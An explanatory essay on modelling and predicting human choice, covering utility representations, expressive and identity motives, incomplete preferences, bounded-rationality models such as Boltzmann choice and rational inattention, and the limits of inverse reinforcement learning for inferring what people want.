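Bossert and Suzumura keep some of the content by representing a norm as a list of the options it forbids on each menu. The rule about apples, for example, forbids taking the apple from a basket that holds only one. The guest's choice then has to be at least as good as everything else the norm permits. They prove that, for any given norm, some ranking fits her choices exactly when those choices meet conditions much like the usual ones.

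A theorist must identify the norm independently of the choices it explains. If they could list the forbidden options after seeing what the guest chose, they could include whatever she passed up, and the norm would fit any behaviour. But someone who had learned the norm by watching other dinners, or by asking, could predict that she will also leave the last slice of cake, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

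### A utility function for any behaviour

The method of assigning 1 to the woman's refusals and 0 to signing works for any deterministic policy, meaning any rule that fixes the next act given the history so far. Let U be a utility function over whole histories, which are complete records of what a person observed and did. U is 1 if the person follows the rule throughout the history and 0 otherwise. Following the rule then guarantees a utility of 1, and no policy can get more.

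As Bales noted, such a function predicts nothing by itself. The woman's first ten refusals fit both "always refuse" and "refuse ten times and then sign". Each rule has its own utility function, so a forecaster has to know what she will do in week eleven before choosing between the functions. If someone decides by tossing a coin, a function that gives both options the same value permits this, but it also permits signing every week.

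Contributors to online forums have argued over whether utility functions are of any use. Some say they are a universal modelling tool because they can represent any agent a computer could simulate. The model need not resemble the person's mind, just as a computer model of a bridge need not be made of steel. Critics reply that this universality is a flaw. Ancient astronomers could fit the motions of the planets with enough crystal spheres, but Newton's theory gave the same predictions with a much shorter description. Similarly, the critics say, predicting a person with a utility function takes more bits than predicting her with a description of her interests and how much she will tolerate.

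The critics are right that fitting every possible behaviour is no achievement, but they overstate how long the utility function must be. Suppose a psychological model, written as a program, predicts the woman's acts from her interests and tolerances. A few extra lines turn it into a utility function that returns 1 when an act matches the prediction and 0 when it doesn't. The function is hardly longer than the psychological model, but it doesn't save any modelling work, because it contains the whole model.

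A utility function is useful for prediction when it is much shorter than the behaviour it covers. "She wants to win" is a short description of a strong chess player, and we can use it to predict her play in positions nobody has seen before, such as that she won't give away her queen for nothing. "She likes money, but not enough to thank that group for 20 dollars" is nearly as short. A defender of utility functions in the same debate proposed giving simpler functions more weight in advance, so that contrived ones count for little. This works to the extent that people usually act for comprehensible purposes, which is an empirical claim about people. The defender conceded that someone who only wants to predict people can probably do better without a utility function, and thought it mattered more for helping people get what they want.

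### Duty, identity and self-image as terms in the function

Several theorists have represented non-instrumental motives by adding a term for duty, identity or meaning to a short utility function. Critics call this tautological, since a theorist can always invent a motive after the fact. Hamlin and Jennings accept that the theory needs more than the possibility of an expressive motive. They predict that people will act expressively more often when they have to give up less to do so.

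Voting in a large election is the standard case of a low price. In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968), William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote the net reward of voting as

R = PB − C + D

where P is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is how much the citizen gains if her candidate wins, C is the cost of voting and D is the satisfaction of doing her duty. She votes if R is positive. Suppose P is one in ten million, B is 10,000 dollars and C is 5 dollars. PB is then a tenth of a cent, so without D she stays at home, and with any D of 5 dollars or more she votes.

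If the only evidence for D is that she voted, the formula doesn't explain why she voted. Riker and Ordeshook measured D separately, using survey questions about civic duty. The formula then predicts that, among people who have the same stake in the result and find voting equally inconvenient, those who report a stronger sense of duty will vote more often. It also predicts that some people will stop voting if their polling station moves further away. It doesn't predict whom they will vote for. Hamlin and Jennings treat that separately, because a voter may go to the polls to express support for a candidate whose victory would leave her worse off.

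Akerlof and Kranton's identity model has a more general form:

*U*ⱼ = *U*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *a*₋ⱼ, *I*ⱼ), with *I*ⱼ = *I*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *a*₋ⱼ; *c*ⱼ, *ε*ⱼ, **P**)

Here *a*ⱼ is what person *j* does, *a*₋ⱼ is what other people do and *I*ⱼ is her self-image. Her self-image depends on the social categories *c*ⱼ she assigns to herself and others, her own characteristics *ε*ⱼ, and the prescriptions **P** for how people in each category should behave. The model can fit almost any conduct if the theorist may choose **P** freely. But if surveys show that people have stopped thinking of a trade as men's work, the model predicts that more women will enter it, even if wages and skills stay the same. If women's entry depended only on wages and skills, the self-image term would not help explain it.

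Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole let people learn about themselves from what they do. A simplified version of the model in their *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) is

*U*(*a*) = (*v* + *wy*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + *μ*E(*v* | *a*, *y*)

where *a* is how much a person gives to a good cause, *v* is how much she cares about it, *w* is how much she cares about money, *y* is the payment for giving and *C* is the cost. The last term is her self-image. She will later remember what she did and what she was paid but not exactly how she felt, so she will have to infer *v* from her own conduct, and *μ* is how much the answer matters to her.

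The model predicts that a small payment can reduce giving. Suppose a woman would rate her own generosity 6 points higher if she gave blood unpaid than if she didn't give. With a payment worth 1 to her, the difference falls to 3, because she might have given for the money. If *μ* is 0.5, the payment adds 1 to her reason for giving, but the 3-point drop takes away 1.5. A large enough payment would outweigh the loss.

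The model also treats an expressive act as instrumental, because it assumes the person acts to bring about a later belief about herself. If the woman who refuses 20 dollars did so for that reason, the memory-erasing pill would change her answer.

Robert Nozick's proposal in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) stays closer to the idea of acting for what an act means. He gives an act A the decision value

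DV(A) = *w*₁CEU(A) + *w*₂EEU(A) + *w*₃SU(A)

CEU is expected utility counting only what the act would cause, and EEU also counts what the act would be evidence of. SU is symbolic utility, the value an act has because of what it stands for, and the *w*s are weights. Unlike the other two terms, SU does not shrink in proportion to the chance that the act will succeed. For example, people may support a minimum wage because it stands for helping the poor. If so, their support should fall less than that of people who care only about results when both groups become convinced that the law is half as likely to help. If both groups reacted alike, that would count against the symbolic term. A defender of the term could say that the bad news had changed what the law stands for, but would need separate evidence of that change.

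### Preferences with gaps

All these formulas assume that the person can rank any two options. Sugden's example of Jane suggests that people sometimes can't. She could not choose between a gamble and £10, and still could not when the sure sum rose by a penny. The philosopher Ruth Chang applies the same reasoning, called the small-improvement argument, to larger choices. Suppose a woman thinks that neither a career in law nor one in an orchestra would be better for her. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better. She finds that it doesn't, so they are not equally good.

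Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a talentless painter, so the two are comparable. If the painter improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, Chang thinks no step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. This argument is less secure than the small-improvement argument because it resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where a series of harmless steps leads to a false conclusion.

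In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman argues that hard choices arise between options on a par, and that they expose a limit of the view that a utility function governs choice. Machine learning needs a utility function, also called a reward or objective function, so it shares the limit. He adds that the problem of making algorithms fair shows that only human agency can resolve the hard choices in designing AI, and concludes that AI cannot and should not make some decisions.

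Even if Goodman is right about who should make hard choices, the argument does not limit what a forecaster can predict, because the forecaster can use its own objective to rank every pair of forecasts even when the woman cannot rank her careers.

A theorist can also represent her gaps, by using a set of utility functions in place of one. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) that preferences over gambles have such a representation if they satisfy suitable versions of the standard axioms other than completeness. Suppose one function gives most weight to pay and another gives most weight to music:

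| Career | Mostly pay | Mostly music |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Law with a higher salary | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Orchestra | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Both functions rank better-paid law above ordinary law, but they disagree about whether the orchestra is better than law, whatever the salary. This reproduces the small-improvement pattern. Chang could object that the set of functions doesn't show whether the careers are on a par or incomparable. The distinction matters for a theory of value, but it matters for prediction only if people behave differently in the two cases.

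The woman still has to take some job. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He recommends looking for a maximal option, one that no other option beats. In the usual theory, people look for an optimal option, one that is at least as good as every other. With all three careers available, better-paid law and the orchestra are both maximal, ordinary law is not, and no option is optimal.

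Treating every choice as a sign of preference can therefore mislead an observer. Suppose the woman picks the orchestra over better-paid law one year and ordinary law over the orchestra the next. She would also take the higher salary for the same legal work, so the observer will infer a circular preference, though neither utility function in her set ranks the options in a circle. A forecaster can use the set to predict firmly that she will never take ordinary law when the better-paid version is on offer. The set gives no probability that she will choose the orchestra over better-paid law, so the forecaster has to estimate that from what she, or people like her, chose before.

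## Models of people who reason within limits

Even when a forecaster can rank a person's options, the person often doesn't choose the best one. Researchers have therefore built models of people who pursue their aims with limited time, knowledge and computation. Most of these models give a probability for each option, which a utility function alone does not.

### Stopping at good enough

The textbook maximiser has to list every option, value every outcome and compare them all. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people do this in complicated choices. He suggested that people often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and look for a satisfactory option. Psychologists call the dividing line an aspiration level, and the strategy is now known as satisficing.

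Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards any offer over 15,000 dollars, his aspiration level, as satisfactory. Suppose he has to answer each offer before he hears the next. If the offers arrive in the order 14,000, 16,000 and 25,000 dollars, he sells for 16,000. In the reverse order, he sells for 25,000. To predict the sale, a forecaster needs to know his aspiration level and the order of the offers. The aspiration level can also change. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, explain that a run of low bids may lead a seller to lower it, while several bids just below it may lead him to raise it.

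Limits like these can make a person easier to predict. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for clearly winning positions and checked the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. A forecaster who knows that a player searches this way can run the same short search.

Satisficing might also explain why the woman refuses 20 dollars to sign the note, if she thinks the sum is too small to bother with. In that case she should also refuse 20 dollars to thank a group she likes.

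### Boltzmann choice as the result of costly thinking

Modellers often use Boltzmann choice, in which people usually but not always take the better option, just as a convenient way to describe noise. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive it from the effort that thinking takes.

Suppose that a person who gave the matter no thought would choose option *x* with probability *p*₀(*x*). These probabilities are her default. By thinking, she can move to new probabilities *p*(*x*), but moving takes effort. She chooses *p* to maximise

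Σ *p*(*x*)U(*x*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

The first sum is her expected utility. The second is zero if she keeps to her default and grows as she departs from it. The larger β is, the smaller the penalty for departing. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from two main assumptions: reaching a less probable outcome carries a larger penalty, and the penalty for a change made in two steps is the sum of the penalties for the steps.

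With two options, the solution is short. Let *p* be the probability that the woman signs, *q* her default probability of signing, and D the utility of signing minus the utility of refusing. Raising *p* a little gains her D per unit of probability. It costs her

(1/β)[log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*q*/(1 − *q*))]

per unit. At the best value of *p*, the gain equals the cost, so

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) · exp(βD)

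Thinking multiplies her default odds of signing by exp(βD). For any number of options, the same reasoning gives

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) exp(βU(*x*)) / Σ *p*₀(*y*) exp(βU(*y*))

where the sum runs over all the options *y*. If the default gives every option the same probability, *p*₀ cancels and ordinary Boltzmann choice remains. At β = 0 she keeps to her default, and as β grows she comes closer to a perfect maximiser.

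### Five refusals in a row

Suppose the woman cares only about money, β is 0.1 per dollar, and by default she is equally likely to sign or refuse. Signing is then worth 20 dollars more than refusing, so her odds of signing are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and she refuses with probability 0.12. One refusal would not be very surprising, but if her weekly choices are independent, the probability of five refusals in a row is 0.12⁵, or about 0.00002.

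Lowering β would make her choices noisier, but even at β = 0, when she ignores the money completely, she would refuse only half the time, and five refusals in a row would have a probability of about 0.03. The campaign office's program posts the offer whenever it estimates her chance of signing at more than 1/15, so it would keep posting the offer every week and lose 2 dollars each time.

Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worst option. With β at −0.2, she would refuse 98 per cent of the time. But she would also be more likely to refuse as the offer rose, and would usually choose 10 dollars over 20 even with no note to sign.

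Changing her utility makes more sense. Suppose she dislikes signing as much as losing 100 dollars. With β back at 0.1, she refuses each offer of 20 dollars with probability 0.9997. The model also predicts that she is equally likely to sign or refuse at 100 dollars and almost certain to sign at 2,000.

Changing her default could produce steady refusals too. If she throws away campaign letters out of habit, her default probability of signing might be 0.01. She would then refuse 20 dollars with probability 0.93, even if money were all she cared about. At β = 0.1, this habit produces the same choices at every price as a dislike of signing worth 46 dollars. The choices differ if she thinks harder. Suppose someone persuades her to take a day over the decision, and this raises β to 0.5. With the habit, she would now sign with probability above 0.99, but with the dislike she would still refuse almost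 every time. Noise around an even default can't produce steady refusals, so explaining them requires a change in her utility or her default.

Single choices are weaker evidence against noise. In the Pakistani experiment, about a quarter of the men turned down 100 rupees in private. If only money and noise mattered, and all the men were equally noisy, the odds of accepting would be 3 to 1 at 100 rupees and 243 to 1 (3⁵ to 1) at 500 rupees. Only about 0.4 per cent would then have turned down 500 rupees, but about 10 per cent did. However, a mixture of careful men and men who ticked boxes at random could produce both figures. Repeating the offers to the same man would help show whether he ticks at random or refuses on principle.

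### Duplicate options and the cost of information

Plain Boltzmann choice gives wrong predictions when an option comes in several versions. If the office encloses a blue pen and a black pen, a modeller might list "sign in blue" and "sign in black" as separate options. With β at 0.1 and only money counting, this lowers her predicted probability of refusing from 0.12 to 0.06, although the second pen gives her no new reason to sign.

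The economist Gérard Debreu made this criticism in 1960, and it is now known as the red-bus, blue-bus problem. A traveller takes the train half the time and the bus half the time. If a second bus is added that differs only in colour, the formula cuts the train's share to a third. The same mistake affects programs that predict how people move. *LESS is More (2020)* describes someone who can go around an obstacle by one path on the left or an equally good one on the right. Adding two similar paths on the right lowers the predicted chance of going left from 0.5 to 0.25. The paper proposes correcting for how similar the paths are.

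Economists who study rational inattention have a different solution. In their models, a person is unsure what each option is worth and decides how much to find out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), assume that she pays a price λ for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty. Her total cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would expect to ask. They prove that if she uses information as well as possible, she chooses option *i* with probability

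P(*i*) = P⁰(*i*) exp(*v*(*i*)/λ) / Σ P⁰(*j*) exp(*v*(*j*)/λ)

where *v*(*i*) is what the option is really worth and P⁰(*i*) is how often she would choose it on average, across all the situations she thinks possible. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with 1/λ in place of β, but here the default follows from her beliefs and the cost of information. If she has no way of telling the options apart beforehand, the formula reduces to plain Boltzmann choice. If she knows that two options are worth the same, she treats them as one, so a second bus takes no passengers from the train.

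The model also allows a new option to make an old one more popular. Suppose a diner can have a reliable meal at one restaurant or gamble on another that is probably bad, and she never bothers to look into the second. Then a friend offers her a bet that pays a lot if the second restaurant is bad and costs her a lot if it is good. The bet makes it worth finding out, and if she learns that the restaurant is good, she may decline the bet and eat there instead. Adding random noise to fixed utilities can never produce this pattern.

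Rational inattention could also explain the woman's refusals. If most campaign letters are worthless, she may sensibly throw them all away unopened. She would then ignore an offer of 500 dollars as readily as one of 20, unless the office printed the sum on the envelope.

Psychologists have a more general idea called resource rationality, in which people make the best possible use of limited time, energy and computation. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, distinguish it from bounded rationality, in which people may settle for something good enough. They point out that resource rationality leads to a regress, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. They conclude that some part of the decision process must be inflexible and that people can only approximate the ideal.

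Ortega and Braun avoid the regress by supposing that people do not reason about their limits. A person samples options at random, remembers the best one so far and stops when her time runs out. To an observer, her choices come close to following the Boltzmann formula, with β standing for the number of samples. Extra samples help less and less. In one of their examples, the numbers run from 1 to 10, each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, and the best time to stop is after about 35 draws.

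### Reasoning a few steps about other people

In Matching Pennies, two fully rational players can reason about each other forever without finding a reason to expect heads or tails. Economists have proposed level-*k* models, in which people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, such as picking heads. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player.

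Suppose Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. At level 1, meaning one step of reasoning, Ann expects Bob to pick heads out of habit, so she picks heads. At level 2, Bob expects this and picks tails. A forecaster who knows the habit and how many steps each player takes can therefore predict their choices, which assuming full rationality would not allow. A forecaster who thinks Bob takes three steps instead of two will wrongly expect heads, because a level-3 Bob would expect Ann to pick tails.

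### Prospect theory

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't cancel out over many choices. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known example in the 1950s. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

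No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the safer option's expected utility minus the riskier option's is 0.11U(1 million) − 0.10U(5 million) in both pairs. Boltzmann choice doesn't help, because it depends only on this difference and so gives the safer option the same probability in both pairs. Ortega and Braun admit that their framework explains Allais's result less directly than it explains why people avoid gambles with unknown odds.

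Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for such patterns. In their theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, count losses more than equal gains, and weight probabilities unevenly. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss typically counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent. Raising a chance from 99 per cent to certainty adds about ten times as much weight as raising it from 10 to 11 per cent, which explains the appeal of the sure million.

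The theory gives a forecaster a formula for errors that go in the same direction each time. It doesn't explain the woman's refusals by itself, because 20 dollars for certain is a gain with no risk. But if she sees signing as a loss of integrity, loss aversion makes that loss count for more than an equal gain. She would then refuse the 20 dollars even if the equal gain were worth only 9 dollars to her. The modeller would first have to include integrity in her utility.

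### Inferring a person's limits

In Boltzmann choice, the chance of a mistake depends on how much worse the mistaken option is, not on how hard the best option is to find. A person might walk to the better of two exits when the route is simple, but settle for the worse one when a maze hides the better one. Each exit is worth the same to her in both cases, so if the routes are also equally long, the formula predicts the same chance of a mistake in both.

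Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the search a person runs to choose an action. They assume the search can stop at any time and still give an answer, as when she looks further and further ahead in a maze. Her budget is the number of steps she takes before stopping. The modeller calculates how probable her observed moves would be under each budget, then estimates her budgets and her aims together. Because a long search includes all the shorter ones, trying every budget takes little more computation than trying the longest.

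They first tested this on simulated agents that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their model predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves exactly, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent could look, while the Boltzmann model's estimates did not differ significantly between agents that looked one step ahead and agents that looked twenty. This was an easy test because the agents worked exactly as the model assumed.

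The next test used 948 games between human players. In each round, a speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple", while one who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" if another patch is also purple. Overall, the model was no better than a Boltzmann model at identifying the colour the speaker meant, and both were right about 83 or 84 per cent of the time. But the first model also inferred that the weakest players always spoke literally and that stronger ones sometimes thought about the listener.

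The model, which varied how long players searched, predicted 44.2 per cent of moves in human chess games. A rival model that varied how widely players explored their options predicted 43.8 per cent, so the gain was tiny. The inferred search budgets are more interesting, because they were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and in games with more time per move.

Faulty memory is a different kind of limit. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) describe someone who looks for her phone in odd places because she has forgotten where she last used it. Her search makes sense given what she believes. They simulated users who had to look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor. At every step, each memory of the object had a fixed chance of vanishing.

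Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right end. Those with a 40 per cent chance of forgetting looked for longer before setting off, and those with a 70 per cent chance sometimes turned back to check. Users who forgot at once guessed without looking. An observer who assumed good memory would probably mistake the turning back for indecision.

Zhu and colleagues' program infers a user's rate of forgetting by keeping a list of possible rates and, for each one, many guesses about what the user now remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the rates and guesses that made the move likely. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and ended at 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, it was slow to distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because both led to similar moves.

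A simulated assistant then used these estimates to choose its help. It mostly left users with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The program was given the layout of the task and the way users forgot, and had to estimate only one number. The study included no tests on people, who may forget in other ways or make mistakes for other reasons. When an observer knows neither a person's aims nor the kind of limit she has, inferring both from her behaviour is much harder.

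### Is every act optimal under some constraint?

Critics worry that a theorist can explain any behaviour as the best someone could do under some constraint, and Bhui and colleagues acknowledge the concern. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) makes it more precise. It proves that, for given prior beliefs, rational inattention with a suitable cost of information can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, a large family in which people add random noise to the value of each option. A cost chosen only to fit the behaviour therefore explains as little as a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person did.

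The usual reply is that researchers can measure constraints separately from the choices those constraints explain. A chess clock shows how long a player has to think, and a memory test shows how quickly someone forgets. Some predictions don't require measuring a constraint directly. For example, *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model (2026)* notes that well-organised information takes less effort to use, so a clearer description should lead to better choices even if the options stay the same. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds only one parameter to the standard model. When new products enter a market, researchers can estimate that parameter from the data in more than one way, so conflicting estimates would count against his model.

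The chess results partly support this reply. Jacob and colleagues inferred players' budgets from their moves and found that the budgets were larger when players had more time. A stricter test would set a player's budget from the available time alone, then predict her moves in a kind of game that wasn't used to fit the model. People also think harder when more is at stake. In Matějka and McKay's model, doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving the cost of information, so a limit measured in a game played for pennies may be too low for a decision about buying a house.

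If a proposed constraint explains why the woman refuses, she will sign once someone removes it. The office could print the sum on the envelope, explain that signing doesn't make her a member, and give her a week to think it over. If she still refuses, a theorist could propose another constraint, but would need evidence for it besides her refusal. A forecaster would do better to conclude that she doesn't want to sign.

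## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

The conclusion that the woman doesn't want to sign assumes that people who understand an offer and have time to think usually do what they want. Computer scientists who write programs to draw such conclusions call the task reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In reward inference, the program infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

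In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two uses for an inferred reward function. A program that copies a good driver needs a reward function that produces good driving, whether or not the driver has it, while a program meant to help someone needs the reward function that person really has.

### When the observer knows how a person plans

Even if an observer knows a commuter's surroundings, her whole policy (what she does in each situation) and that she follows Boltzmann choice, many reward functions will still fit her behaviour. For example, adding 5 to any one of them whenever she arrives at the station and subtracting 5 whenever she leaves produces another that fits equally well. A route through the station gains 5 and then loses it, so she has no new reason to take or avoid that route.

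Researchers call this change potential shaping. In general, it adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Φ can be any function of the state, and the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at the station and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact result for a standard version of Boltzmann choice, in which two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a term of this kind.

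The reason is that there are too few equations. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work in economics and machine learning, explains that one extra restriction per state supplies the 10 missing equations. An economist might assume, for example, that doing nothing always has a reward of 0. This works only if the observer already knows the person's discount factor and her beliefs about what her actions will lead to.

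### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's policy π but not how she plans. The observer has to find both her reward function *R* and her "planner" *p*, the procedure that turns *R* into π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes.

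Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem.

They then describe three pairs that fit everything a person does but are useless as accounts of what she wants:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
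| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, slips of the pen included |
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and refuses by reflex |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

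This ambiguity can lead someone who is trying to help to make the wrong choice. Suppose an assistant has to answer the letter for her. Signing might be worth 1 to her and refusing −1, or the reverse. If the assistant signs, she loses either nothing or 2 compared with the better answer. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average either way. No way of answering guarantees an average loss below 1, half the worst possible loss.

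The same holds in general. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one, measured by the person's true reward function. Let *M* be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function, and let *R* be a reward function under which some policy has that regret. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to at least *M*, so one of them is at least *M*/2. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) takes this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive corrupted rewards. In the paper's published reviews, one referee complained that this part was hardly new and said the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

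### Why simpler explanations don't help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows.

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code. So a program for any pair that fits the woman's behaviour is also, with a small addition, a program for her policy, and no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
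2. Given her policy, a few lines of code produce any of the three useless pairs.
3. The useless pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. A reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong, contains a lot of information that her policy doesn't. It is therefore more complex, and a preference for simplicity will reject it.

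The first three steps amount to a proof, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which answers to Allais's gambles are rational. Such judgements seem to depend on who is making them as well as on the behaviour.

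The referee who called the regret result unoriginal also thought the submitted version had not justified the fourth step, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another referee objected that the paper had no experiments with people. The fourth step is still the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has written out a reasonable pair and measured its length.

A second argument doesn't need that step. If (*p*, *R*) fits someone's behaviour, so does a pair with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever that function rewards. This reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

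### Dislike or pride

Two ordinary explanations of the woman's refusals raise the same problem as the implausible one that she always does what she likes least. She may dislike thanking the group more than she wants the 20 dollars. Or she may want the money and see no real harm in signing, but throw the letter away in a moment of pride when she reads it. The first explanation attributes the refusal to her reward function and the second to her planner.

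Both explanations fit every refusal so far, but they differ on what would help her. A friend who signed on her behalf would wrong her if she dislikes thanking the group, but would be doing her a favour if pride keeps stopping her from taking money she wants. Asking her may not settle it, because what she says is also behaviour, and a proud woman might say that she never wanted the money.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the theorem, compares this with physics. A theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would make the same predictions as general relativity, so a physicist could use either. Two theories of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that tries to give people what they want will act very differently depending on which it accepts. A commenter gives the example of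 a man who drinks coffee every morning. A program might infer that he would rather not need coffee and drinks it by mistake. By similar reasoning, it might infer that he wants heroin and is making a mistake by not trying it.

### What follows for prediction

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer knows the person's whole policy and so can already predict everything she does, but still can't work out what she wants from the policy alone. If the dislike and pride explanations implied the same policy in every possible situation, the campaign office could use either to estimate the chance that she will sign, and the wrong one would be just as accurate.

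Real observers see people in only a few situations, and explanations that fit what they see may lead to different predictions elsewhere. Suppose the office changes the offer, so that it will record her thanks and pay her unless she writes back to object. If she dislikes thanking the group, she will probably object. If her pride only stops her when someone asks her to do the thanking herself, she may accept the money without objecting. Suppose the office gives the dislike explanation a probability of 0.7 and the pride explanation 0.3, and thinks she would object with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The probability that she objects is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. If she does object, the probability of the dislike explanation rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95.

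A defender of the pride explanation could reply that the new letter also provokes her pride. The revised explanation would then give the same forecast for this letter as the dislike explanation, though their forecasts for another letter might still differ. If the defender revised it until the forecasts matched for every possible letter, the office could predict her responses without choosing between the two explanations.

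A forecaster can also first fit a model of what the person does and then compute a reward function, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proposes. If the assumption about how she plans is wrong, the second step still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be hers. The mistake doesn't affect the model of what she does.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

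People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. One might be that what a person says she wants when calm counts for more than what she does when angry. If the woman calmly says she wishes she had taken the money, this assumption favours the pride explanation.

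Another approach is to look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Alice has a very strong hand and calls, which ends the betting and gives the pot to whoever has the better cards. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is stronger. In this situation, the reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites.

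If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would work only if the names in the code were accurate, and a human brain has no such names. If Alice were human, an observer could more easily watch what she does when she already knows Bob's cards, but interpreting her behaviour would also require assumptions about people.

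### Learning the planner from data

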